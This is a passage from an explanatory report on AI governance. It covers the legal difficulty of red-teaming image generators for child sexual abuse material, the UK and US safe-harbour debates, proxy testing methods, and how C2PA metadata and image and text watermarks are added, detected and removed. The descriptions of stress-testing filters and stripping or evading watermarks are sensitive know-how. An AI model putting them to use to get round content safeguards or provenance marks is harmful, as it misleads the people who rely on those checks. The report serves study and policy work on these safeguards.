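Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000. Both states say the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. That claim is much closer to the test in the EU's new ban. Both cases remain undecided. The courts will have to establish how Grok behaved at particular times. This may be difficult, since Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested it shortly before filing.

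## How can developers test for material that is illegal to make?

Companies test most safeguards by attacking them and counting the failures. To find out whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM), testers would have to ask it for some, and each time the safeguards failed, they would have an illegal image and risk committing a crime.

Companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for images that are illegal to make, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), so they can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. An engineer would normally check a repaired filter by repeating the attack that defeated it, which carries the same risk. Yet the EU's ban requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" this material, and the Safety by Design signatories have promised to test for it repeatedly.

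### Who faces the risk

Individual employees may face legal risk as well as the company. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, lists developers, researchers and company representatives among those who can face legal risk from providing a model.

Company policies also forbid outside researchers to get round the safeguards of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even to look for dangers, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise of legal protection for people who test in good faith. But a company can waive only its own terms, so it can't give anyone permission to make CSAM.

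An auditor hired by the company has the same problem and also has trouble verifying the results. Keeping the images from a failed test would put CSAM in the company's audit file, but if the company deletes them, the auditor has to rely on a table of numbers.

The law also varies by country. Britain bans making or possessing CSAM in all contexts, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. EU law allows authorised testing where national law permits it, so the same test could be legal in one member state and a crime in another.

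Testing for non-consensual intimate imagery of adults is much easier because adults, unlike children, can consent to the tests. A company can pay adult volunteers, get their explicit consent to each test, and see whether its photo editor will undress them.

### The UK's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025, the British government announced a plan to let approved organisations test models for CSAM. The plan is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which allow a minister to create a defence for authorised testers by regulation. That power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the defence will exist only once the minister has made regulations and both Houses of Parliament have approved them. There was no sign of such regulations by early December 2026, so a British company that generated test images today could not rely on the scheme.

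The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number" of organisations. Ministers could also authorise their own officials.

The Act leaves the conditions to the regulations and to individual authorisations. Ministers may charge fees to recover their costs, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office are to consult experts from industry, child protection, the police and universities on how to prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing.

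The defence could cover more than abuse images. The Act's list of offences includes extreme pornography, intimate images of adults, and possession of written advice on abusing children. The last of these matters for text generators. Authorised testers could also examine models that offenders have adapted to produce CSAM. Possessing such models will become illegal under a separate offence in the Act that is not yet in force.

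One minister will run the scheme for the whole UK. When a committee of the Scottish Parliament asked why Scottish ministers would be consulted but could not veto the regulations, the British government replied that requiring their consent could slow the scheme down and that separate powers might lead to different rules, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill*. Speed is a fair argument because models change every few months, but it is less persuasive while the regulations do not exist.

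The scheme permits testing but does not require it, so a careless developer can choose not to apply. In February 2026, the junior technology minister gave a member of parliament a written answer on the likely effect of making tests compulsory, but made no commitment beyond saying that "no option is off the table" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Careful developers that are not selected will still need substitutes, as will foreign companies that are not prepared to test in Britain and keep the images there.

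### The American debate

In 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 52 people, including platform staff, police, teachers and victims, for a report on AI-generated CSAM. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* lists the groups interviewed. The researchers found that legal risk was holding back this kind of testing at mainstream AI companies. Thorn makes the same complaint even though it has no model to sell, whereas AI companies have an obvious interest in blaming the law for tests they didn't run. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said it would do more testing itself if it knew which parts were legally risky (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

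Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for companies that test their models for CSAM. She has also suggested quicker routes. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it did for computer-security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could revoke either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but there are too many for that to work widely.

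The main objection to a safe harbour is that an offender could pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. This would exclude someone who invents the excuse after being arrested. It would do less to stop someone who registers a company first, so the British approach of approving each tester in advance seems safer, though slower. Pfefferkorn's limit would also exclude independent researchers. Pfefferkorn has also met the political objection that a safe harbour would help big technology companies when Congress should be punishing them.

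Some states have acted before the federal government. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends that other states create a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". But federal law has no such exception, and a state can't exempt anyone from it.

The closest federal proposal deals with training data. A Senate bill that John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025 would protect companies that act in good faith and follow new guidelines for removing abuse material from their datasets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. That would help a company search the data it has collected, but it isn't permission to make new images in a test.

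Pfefferkorn explains in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that a federal judge held that the Constitution protected a defendant's private possession of AI-generated abuse images, and that the government appealed. The other three charges in the case survived. Even if the ruling stands, it is little help to a company, because its staff would be producing images at work and passing them to colleagues.

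In a New York Times article of 12 January 2026, after the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings on a safe harbour (Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*). Grok is not the best example of the problem, because many of its users simply asked it to put women in bikinis, and xAI could have tested that request lawfully on photographs of consenting adults. Legal risk may explain why a company doesn't know how its model handles the hardest cases, but not why it missed problems it could have tested for lawfully.

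### Testing without making the images

Thorn suggests testing the two components of CSAM separately. Testers ask for ordinary pictures of children and for pictures of nude adults, and if the model can produce both, Thorn assumes it can combine them. A model passes if it can't produce one of the two, which is good evidence that someone typing simple requests won't get CSAM from it. But a pass doesn't show that the model will still lack that component after fine-tuning, and it means little for a photo editor, because a user who uploads a picture of a child has supplied one of the components. The test also ignores filters, so a model that fails could still be part of a service that blocks every abusive request.

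Harmless proxies, such as a child wearing glasses, test whether a model can combine concepts at all. If a model repeatedly fails to draw a child with glasses, it probably can't manage anything more complicated involving a child. The proxy can't show how the difficulty of generating glasses compares with that of generating sexual content. It also doesn't test the filters, since no sensible filter blocks glasses. To test those, a company could temporarily ban a harmless subject, such as bicycles, and pay testers to try to obtain a picture of one. If they fail, the filters are properly connected and hard to bypass with prompts. This test doesn't show whether the real classifier can tell a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old.

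Testers can also check prompts without producing any images. They disconnect the image generator, send abusive requests to the chatbot and the prompt filter, and count the refusals. They can easily repeat this after every update. A pass shows that the service refuses those requests as worded, but not what the image model would have drawn from a request that got through, or how the service handles an innocent-sounding request with a photograph attached. The method also doesn't solve the problem for text generators, because the reply may itself be illegal, as written advice on abusing children is in Britain.

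Automated scoring comes closest to a full test. The system generates a picture, a classifier scores it, and the software deletes it before anyone sees or stores it. Low scores across many attempts suggest that the whole service, including the model and its filters, rarely produces CSAM. But the result depends on the classifier's accuracy, which nobody can check by looking at the pictures. If the company uses the same classifier for the test and for its output filter, the test is worthless, because every picture that gets past the filter will also pass the test. Quick deletion also doesn't clearly solve the legal problem, because making the picture may already have been a crime.

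The remaining option is to let a child-protection body do the testing. This gives the best evidence available, because an expert examines the real output instead of relying on a proxy or classifier. However, a body that is allowed to review existing abuse images isn't necessarily allowed to generate new ones. Even the IWF, whose analysts view such material every day, needs authorisation under the new British scheme before it can test models this way. Mithani reports that NCMEC is the only group the US federal government authorises to handle CSAM.

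Working through partners is also slow. Thorn's engineers can't inspect the material when one of their detection models performs badly, so they wait for feedback from organisations that can. A generator's developer would face similar delays. A pass would apply only to the version the partner had tested, and the developer might have released another by the time the result came back.

### The people who look

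Viewing abuse imagery does well-documented psychological harm to moderators, police officers and data labellers, and realistic synthetic images are probably not much easier to view. Software can reduce the exposure by sorting and blurring the images first, but people still need to check some of its results to find out how often it is wrong.

Sampling greatly reduces the number of pictures that people have to review. Suppose a classifier flags 20,000 test pictures. Reviewers who check a random 400 can estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. Checking the pictures that the classifier didn't flag takes a larger sample, because abuse images should be rare among them, but most of those pictures will be harmless.

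### What a regulator could ask to see

A company's statement that it "red-teams for child safety" is almost useless to a regulator without details such as the number and type of requests the testers tried, the failures they found, the version of the model they tested, and what the engineers changed afterwards. The regulator could also ask which hash lists the company ran on its training data and when, what its filters miss on labelled examples, and how long it took to fix problems that users reported. The timing of tests matters because their results can become outdated. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, says companies may need to repeat tests when a model or product feature changes materially.

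A perfect score needs some arithmetic too. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate *r* that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000. If users then made a million abusive requests, the service could produce 1,000 abuse images despite its perfect score. Even this assumes that the testers' requests resemble those of real offenders, who keep adjusting theirs until something works.

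Developers have no shared benchmark for how many attempts are enough or what failure rate counts as a pass. In December 2025, AISI and Thorn published a voluntary protocol with practical steps for developers and sites that host models. It lists the reliable detection of CSAM in a model's output as an unsolved problem, which makes any pass mark hard to set. Thorn is working with standards bodies to make safeguards "measurable and auditable" (Thorn, 2025), so that outsiders can check them.

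Each company currently writes its own test, so one that reports blocking 99% of abusive requests may have weaker safeguards than one that reports 95% on a harder test. An authorised body could run the same secret set of abusive prompts on every company's model. Publishing the prompts would be a mistake, because offenders could learn from them and developers could train their models to refuse exactly those requests.

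## How are AI outputs marked, and how is a mark detected?

To help a newspaper editor find out whether a camera took a photograph, an AI provider has to mark what its models produce. It can attach a signed record to each file, hide a signal in the content itself, or keep a fingerprint of every output and check suspicious files against those fingerprints.

All of these methods need the provider's cooperation. Software that looks for typical AI phrasing works without it, but can mistake human writing for AI output because people can write in that style too.

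### Signed metadata

The main format for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. Users usually see it as Content Credentials. Camera makers and photo-editing programs also use it, and Anthropic's Claude models attach it to PNG, JPG and SVG files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

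When a generator finishes a picture, the provider's software creates the record in four steps:

1. It writes short statements about the picture, for example that a generative model made it, and which program created the file.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the record, and adds this hash to the statements. The hash ties the record to this one file.
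3. It hashes each statement, puts the hashes in a list, and signs the list with the company's private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
4. It adds a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who owns the public key, and usually a timestamp from an independent service. Then it stores everything in the file.

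A checking tool confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted authority and that the signature matches the list. It then recomputes the hashes of the statements and the picture. If someone has changed even a single pixel since the signing, the picture's hash no longer matches the recorded one.

If someone changes "made with a generative model" to "taken with a camera", the statement no longer matches its hash in the signed list. They can correct the hash too, but then the signature no longer matches the list, and they can't sign a new list in the company's name without its private key.

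Legitimate edits also change a picture's hash, so an editing program that supports C2PA writes a new record that includes the old one. If a model generates a picture and a designer then crops it, the picture's history can show both steps.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the record's statements are true, so trusting the record means trusting the company that signed it. The record is also stored separately from the image's pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. Even so, C2PA has little competition. The EU's code of practice on marking calls for signed, tamper-evident metadata without naming a format, and IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, concludes that only C2PA fits the description.

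### Watermarks in pictures, sound and video

A watermark is part of the content, so it usually survives a screenshot. It has to be strong enough for a detector to find after ordinary handling but too weak for people to notice. MIT lecture notes describe this as a fundamental trade-off in marking a finished image by changing its pixels.

Google DeepMind's SynthID marks images after they are generated, so a provider can use it with any image model and update it without retraining that model. It uses two neural networks trained together. One makes tiny changes across the whole image, and the other learns to tell changed images from unchanged ones. During training, the images are cropped, compressed and recoloured before they reach the second network, so the networks learn a pattern that survives such edits. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID for its generated images, according to Android Authority's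 *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

Audio watermarking works in much the same way. AudioSeal, a system from Meta, adds a faint signal to a finished recording. Its detector gives a separate score to each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio, so it can show which sentence of a long interview is synthetic.

Google DeepMind extended SynthID to video in 2024, as it announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*. Video gives a detector more evidence than a single image, because the detector can combine the scores of many frames. If errors were independent across frames, 100 frames would give a signal ten times as strong as one frame. The real gain is smaller, since video compression tends to damage neighbouring frames in similar ways.

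A provider can also add the mark before generating the image. Tree-Ring, which researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, hides a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. The software describes the noise as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and sets some of the waves' values to form rings. The model then turns the noise into an image as usual. The mark affects the layout of the whole image instead of adding a faint texture to the finished pixels.

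To find the rings, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards, estimates the noise that the picture came from, and compares its waves with the secret pattern. This doesn't require the original prompt, but it does require the model or a close relative. It also takes far more computation than one pass through a detection network, a drawback for a service that checks millions of uploads. The method can in principle work for any generator that starts from noise, including video and audio generators.

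Stable Signature, from researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria, trains the mark into the model. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture and use a separate network, the decoder, to expand it into pixels. Stable Signature fine-tunes the decoder so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden string of 48 bits. There is then no separate marking step for the provider to run or for users to skip. This makes the approach attractive for open-weight models, although a user can still avoid the mark by replacing the decoder.

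The detector extracts 48 bits from the picture being checked and counts how many match the provider's string. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches about half the time, and the chance that at least 41 of the 48 match by luck is about 1 in 3.2 million. A provider can therefore tolerate up to seven damaged bits and still make very few false accusations, as long as the bits from unmarked pictures really do behave like independent coin tosses.

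### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can also keep a record of its outputs instead of marking them. With fingerprinting, it computes a perceptual hash of each picture it generates and stores the hash in a database. When someone submits a picture, the software looks for a close match. With logging, the provider keeps the output itself, which also works for text.

Nobody can remove a fingerprint by cleaning the file, because the provider stores the fingerprint in its own database. But the provider has to keep that database for as long as it wants to recognise its outputs. A log of users' conversations is also a serious privacy risk, and a database can't cover pictures people generate on their own computers. The EU code treats fingerprinting and logging as optional extras.

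False matches also become more likely as the database grows. Suppose two unrelated pictures have a one in a trillion chance of having matching fingerprints. If the provider has stored 10 billion fingerprints, a genuine photograph has about a 1% chance of matching at least one of them.

### How a language model chooses its words

A text watermark has to go into the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts these scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them.

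A language model often has hardly any choice of next word. After "The capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability goes to "Berlin". But after "The weather today is cold and", the words "grey" and "overcast" might each get about half. Raschka points out in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* that a short passage with seven such two-way choices already has 128 possible versions, all of them good.

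A computer normally makes these draws with a pseudorandom function, a formula whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know its input. The same input always gives the same result. A text watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens as the input. The choices still look random to readers, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers later and check whether the words fit them. The detector doesn't need the prompt, and in most schemes it doesn't need the language model either.

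Anthropic compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is no different for the players, but someone who knows the digits and sees a list of the moves can tell that they didn't come from a die.

### The green list

The easiest text watermark to understand dates from 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, δ, so the model chooses green tokens more often than it would by chance.

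To test a text, the detector rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens. Let *T* be the number of tokens, *g* the number that are green, and *γ* the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text written without the key should contain about *γT* green tokens, and the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and the green list covers half the vocabulary. Without the watermark, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.24. The chance of unwatermarked text scoring that high is about 1 in 90,000. A university that used 4.24 as its threshold and tested a million human essays would wrongly flag about 11.

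The calculation assumes the tokens are independent pieces of evidence. Repeating a phrase breaks this assumption because the key gives the same result each time. Well-designed detectors therefore count each repeated sequence only once.

The green list can make errors more likely because it changes the model's probabilities. With δ = 2, a model choosing between a green word and a red word that were equally likely picks the green one 88% of the time instead of 50%, which does no harm if both words are good. But if the correct word is red with a probability of 99.9%, and the wrong alternatives are all green, the combined probability of the wrong words rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Errors at that point in the text are still rare, but seven times as common.

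### Aaronson's proposal

In 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this problem. He presented it that November, before ChatGPT came out, in a talk he posted as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. His later account, *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes it as replacing some of the model's randomness with the output of a keyed pseudorandom function.

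For each possible token, the function produces a number *R* between 0 and 1. The software then computes *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives the token, and chooses the token with the highest result. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and gets *R* = 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and gets *R* = 0.8. The results are 0.5^1.67 ≈ 0.31 and 0.8^2.5 ≈ 0.57, so the software chooses "grey". Different preceding words would change these numbers, and the software might then choose "overcast".

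Over many keys, "overcast" is chosen exactly 60% of the time. Choosing the token with the largest *R*^(1/*p*) is the same as choosing the one with the smallest −ln(*R*)/*p*. If *R* is random, that value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate *p*. Among several such events, the probability that a given one happens first is its share of the total rate. Because the tokens' probabilities add up to 1, each token is chosen with probability *p*.

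The chosen tokens tend to have high values of *R*, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − *R*) for every token in the text. Without the watermark, each token contributes 1 on average, so 100 tokens should score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. With the watermark, if the model had two equally likely options for each token, the average contribution rises to 1.5 and the same number of tokens scores about 150, five standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

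Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give a more general result. The expected score of a watermarked text is at least

*T* + (π²/6 − 1)*H*

where *H* measures the model's uncertainty over the whole text. The constant in the brackets is about 0.64. If the model was certain of every word, *H* is 0 and the formula guarantees nothing beyond the ordinary score.

With Aaronson's method, the same prompt and key always give the same answer, so a user who asks for another version of a poem gets the same poem again. The model can also get stuck in a loop when a phrase recurs. TextSeal, a watermark that Sander and colleagues developed at Meta, switches at random between two keys to restore some variety, but this slightly weakens the watermark's signal.

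### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind described SynthID-Text in *Nature* in October 2024 and released it as open-source software, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). It is based on a knockout tournament between possible next tokens. *MirrorMark* (2026) explains that for a tournament with *L* rounds, or layers, the software draws 2^*L* candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear many times. It pairs them at random, and the token with the higher keyed value in each pair wins.

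A tournament with two layers needs four candidates. Suppose the model draws "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "chilly", and every keyed value is either 0 or 1. In the first layer, "overcast" has a 1 and the other words have a 0, so "overcast" beats the first "grey". The second "grey" ties with "chilly" and wins the coin toss. The second layer uses new values, in which "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0, so the model writes "grey".

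Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends 20 to 30 layers. A real tournament with 30 layers would need more than a billion candidates for every word, so the software calculates the effect on the probabilities directly. One layer changes a token's probability from *p* to

*p*(1 + *v* − *G*)

where *v* is the token's keyed value and *G* is the total probability of all the tokens with a 1. Take "overcast" at 0.6 and "grey" at 0.4. If only "overcast" has a 1, its probability rises to 0.84. If only "grey" has a 1, the probability of "overcast" falls to 0.36. Those two cases are equally likely and average exactly 0.6, and if both words have the same value, nothing changes. Over many keys, the tournament therefore leaves the model's preferences as they were.

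The detector recomputes the values and averages them over all tokens and layers. In unmarked text the average is about 0.5. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, gives the standard deviation of this average as √(1/(4*mn*)) for *n* tokens and *m* layers. With 200 tokens and 30 layers that is about 0.0065, so an average of 0.53 would be more than four standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

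Each extra layer helps less than the one before. Once the probability of "overcast" has risen to 0.84, the next layer has less room to change it. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates DeepMind's proof of these diminishing returns. In *More Haste, Less Speed*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that weakening every layer a little made the watermark as a whole easier to detect. For 150-token texts from a small Llama model, this change raised the true positive rate from 75.1% to 79.7%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

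SynthID-Text also comes with a trained detector, which learns from at least 10,000 marked and unmarked examples and reports "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain". Google's *SynthID* documentation says developers can set its thresholds to get the error rates they want. Sander and colleagues distrust the detector because they found it did much worse on kinds of text it hadn't learned from. They work on a rival watermark and couldn't reproduce Google's results, so their verdict calls for some caution. But their general point is sound, because a threshold that gives one false alarm in 10,000 news articles may give many more on schoolchildren's essays. A test with a known chance of error is much easier to defend when a false alarm could get a student expelled.

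Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act. It hasn't published the watermark's settings. It has since added the watermark to many older models, which Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists. For six of these older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings that control how randomly the model picks each token. If the software always picks the most likely token, there are no random choices to mark.

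### Does the watermark make the text worse?

The proofs show that a good watermark leaves the probability of each choice the model makes unchanged on average over many keys. They don't fully extend to whole answers, because if the same few words recur in one answer, the key produces the same numbers again and pushes the model towards the same continuation. Google's software avoids this by leaving recently repeated sequences unmarked.

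DeepMind gave some Gemini users answers from a watermarked model and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary model. The test covered about 20 million responses, according to Nature Asia, and Anthropic reports no statistically significant difference in the ratings. In a controlled study, also by DeepMind, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. These results apply to the version of SynthID-Text that preserves the model's probabilities. Another version slightly reduces quality to make the mark stronger.

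With so many responses, even a small drop in satisfaction should have shown up. But most people don't rate most answers, and a thumbs-up is weak evidence of whether a program has a subtle bug. Controlled tests are better at finding that sort of damage.

Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal by having human judges compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages without knowing which answer was watermarked. The judges had no clear preference in 79% of the pairs. They preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the ordinary one in 620. The researchers also showed statistically that any overall gap in preference was smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to find a difference.

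They then gave a watermarked model 12 standard tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and common sense. Its average was the same as the ordinary model's, 70.6%, at the lower of two randomness settings, and 0.2 points lower at the higher one. It did worse at programming, scoring 3.7 points lower at both settings on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems. That is a difference of about six problems. In every problem that it failed and the ordinary model solved, it had left out a line that imports a standard component. The researchers attribute the differences to chance, and they may well be right, since some other scores rose by two points or more. Still, a thumbs-up rating would never reveal a fault as small as a missing import line, and someone should repeat the test with more problems.

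The clearer drawback is less variety, since watermarked answers to the same prompt can resemble each other more than ordinary ones would. Someone who reads a single answer can't notice this, but someone who asks for fifty product names might. Watermarking barely slows generation. In the same paper, SynthID-Text added about 1% or less to the time needed for each token, and TextSeal added even less.

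### Text that carries little signal

A watermark can only use choices that the model might have made differently. Chen and colleagues give the expected share of 1s after one layer of SynthID-Text as

3/4 − (1/4)Σ*p*²

where Σ*p*² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. With two equally likely words the sum is 0.5 and the share is 62.5%, well above the 50% that chance would give. If one word is certain, the sum is 1 and the share is exactly 50%, so the word contains no trace of the key.

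Factual statements often give the model little choice of words, which leaves little room for a watermark. In Anthropic's example, the only right continuation of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica". Computer code also has many such points, since a program may stop working if the model picks a different symbol. Comments in the code leave more freedom and can carry more of the mark.

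Predictable words also add noise that makes the signal from the other words harder to detect. In a program of 1,000 tokens, the model might have a free choice between two options only 100 times. With Aaronson's method, those 100 choices raise the expected score by 50, with or without the other 900 tokens. But the standard deviation is about 32 for all 1,000 tokens, compared with 10 for the 100 choices alone. The expected score is therefore only 1.6 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, and about one in 18 unmarked texts scores that high by chance.

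Proofreading causes the same difficulty. If a person writes 1,000 words and the model changes 20 of them, the 980 human words add noise but no signal. A translation, by contrast, carries a full watermark because the model chose every word.

Short texts are hard to detect even if the model chose freely. In the green-list example, 65% of the tokens were green. If the text had only 40 tokens and the same share, z would be 1.9 instead of 4.24, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 1 in 35. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of length on unedited text from the small Llama model with SynthID-Text at its normal strength:

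| False positive rate | Detected at 150 tokens | Detected at 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75.1% | 93.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 61.9% | 83.5% |

A typical email is shorter than 150 tokens. For a text that short, whoever runs the detector has to accept either missing more marked texts or making more false accusations.

A detector can search a long document for the marked part. Sander and colleagues hid 400 watermarked tokens in unmarked Wikipedia text. Detectors that scored the whole document missed the watermark once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. A detector that tested many stretches separately still found the passage in a 12,000-token document, using a higher threshold to offset the extra chances of a false alarm. This detector failed when the researchers scattered the 400 tokens over five places in an 8,000-token document.

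### What a positive result means

A positive result means the provider's model was probably involved in producing the text. Anthropic states that its detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a refugee writes her story in Arabic and has Claude translate it, the English text will have a strong watermark, although every event and idea in it is hers. The mark doesn't identify the user either. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about the person, organisation or conversation.

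A teacher who gets a positive result still has to ask what the student used the model for. The model might have written the essay, or it might have polished the English of a student who struggles with the language, and some schools allow such polishing.

As with pictures, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a person made the work. The text may be too short or too predictable for a mark to be detected, or someone may have rewritten it. Each provider also has its own key, so a detector for Claude can't recognise text from Gemini, and a fact-checker may have to try several companies' detectors. Suppose 30 of 100 essays are AI-written, 20 with a model that adds a mark and 10 with one that doesn't. A detector that catches 90% of the marked essays will flag 18. Of the 82 it doesn't flag, 12 will be AI-written, or about one in seven.

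For now, most people can't test Claude's text for a mark. Anthropic limits its text detector to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational bodies, and to some companies that need it for their own compliance. It also offers a free public tool for checking the signed records on files.

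## How well do the marks hold up against editing, removal and forgery?

A marked picture can lose its mark by accident, for instance when someone crops it or posts it on a site that strips metadata. Someone can also remove the mark on purpose. A genuine photograph can test positive for an AI mark, either because a forger added one or because the detector raised a false alarm. Developers mostly test whether marks survive, but *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) points out that those results don't show how easily someone can forge a mark.

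### Ordinary handling

Signed metadata is the most fragile kind of mark. X strips it from every upload. When *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked 200 OpenAI images from X, none still had a signed C2PA record, but OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark in 36 of them. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark and most of the pictures had probably never carried one, so 36 in 200 is not a survival rate. Metadata can also disappear before a file reaches a platform. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop and uploading it elsewhere was enough to remove the metadata.

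Watermarks in pictures can hold up much better. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (*SynthID-Image*, 2025) tested the version of SynthID that Google offers to partner companies on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 everyday alterations, such as compression, small rotations, photo filters and added text. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID's detector caught 99.98% of the marked images, and the best rival caught 90.62%. When several harsh alterations were combined, SynthID detected 98%, and no rival detected more than 56%.

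These figures probably overstate how well SynthID holds up, since Google chose the alterations and trains the system to resist such edits. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no common benchmark exists yet, so providers mostly grade themselves. Ordinary copying can also defeat SynthID. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, saw Google's detector fail on a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image.

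Meta says its own watermark, Content Seal, survives cropping. In July 2026 Reuters tested this on 40 images from Meta's generator. Meta's detector recognised all the originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, according to OODA Loop's *Meta AI image detector fails*. With only 40 images, the true miss rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. But people often crop pictures this much, for example to remove a stranger.

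Converting an image to another medium can weaken its watermark even more. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, cites a watermark whose detection rate fell to 36.3% after software turned the still image into a video. The review found no method that works across many generators, is efficient to check and survives every common way of reusing a picture.

### Do platforms show the marks?

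A mark that survives an upload helps ordinary readers only if the platform looks for it and shows them a label. Indicator first audited platforms' labelling in October 2025, using 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled only 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, as Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes:

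| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Many of the remaining failures had simple causes, and nobody in these audits was trying to hide that content was AI-made. Meta's generator, for example, used an older metadata field instead of attaching C2PA records, although Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't because they weren't reading that field. Some platforms also read C2PA records internally but never show users the result. A better watermark wouldn't help on a platform that doesn't check for one.

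### Deliberate removal

In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a public competition in removing watermarks, called "Erasing the Invisible". *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes its two tracks, each with 300 marked images. In one, participants knew the type of watermark but not its settings, and in the other they knew nothing about the watermark. The organisers scored each entry on how many marks a detector could still find, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and on how much image quality had declined.

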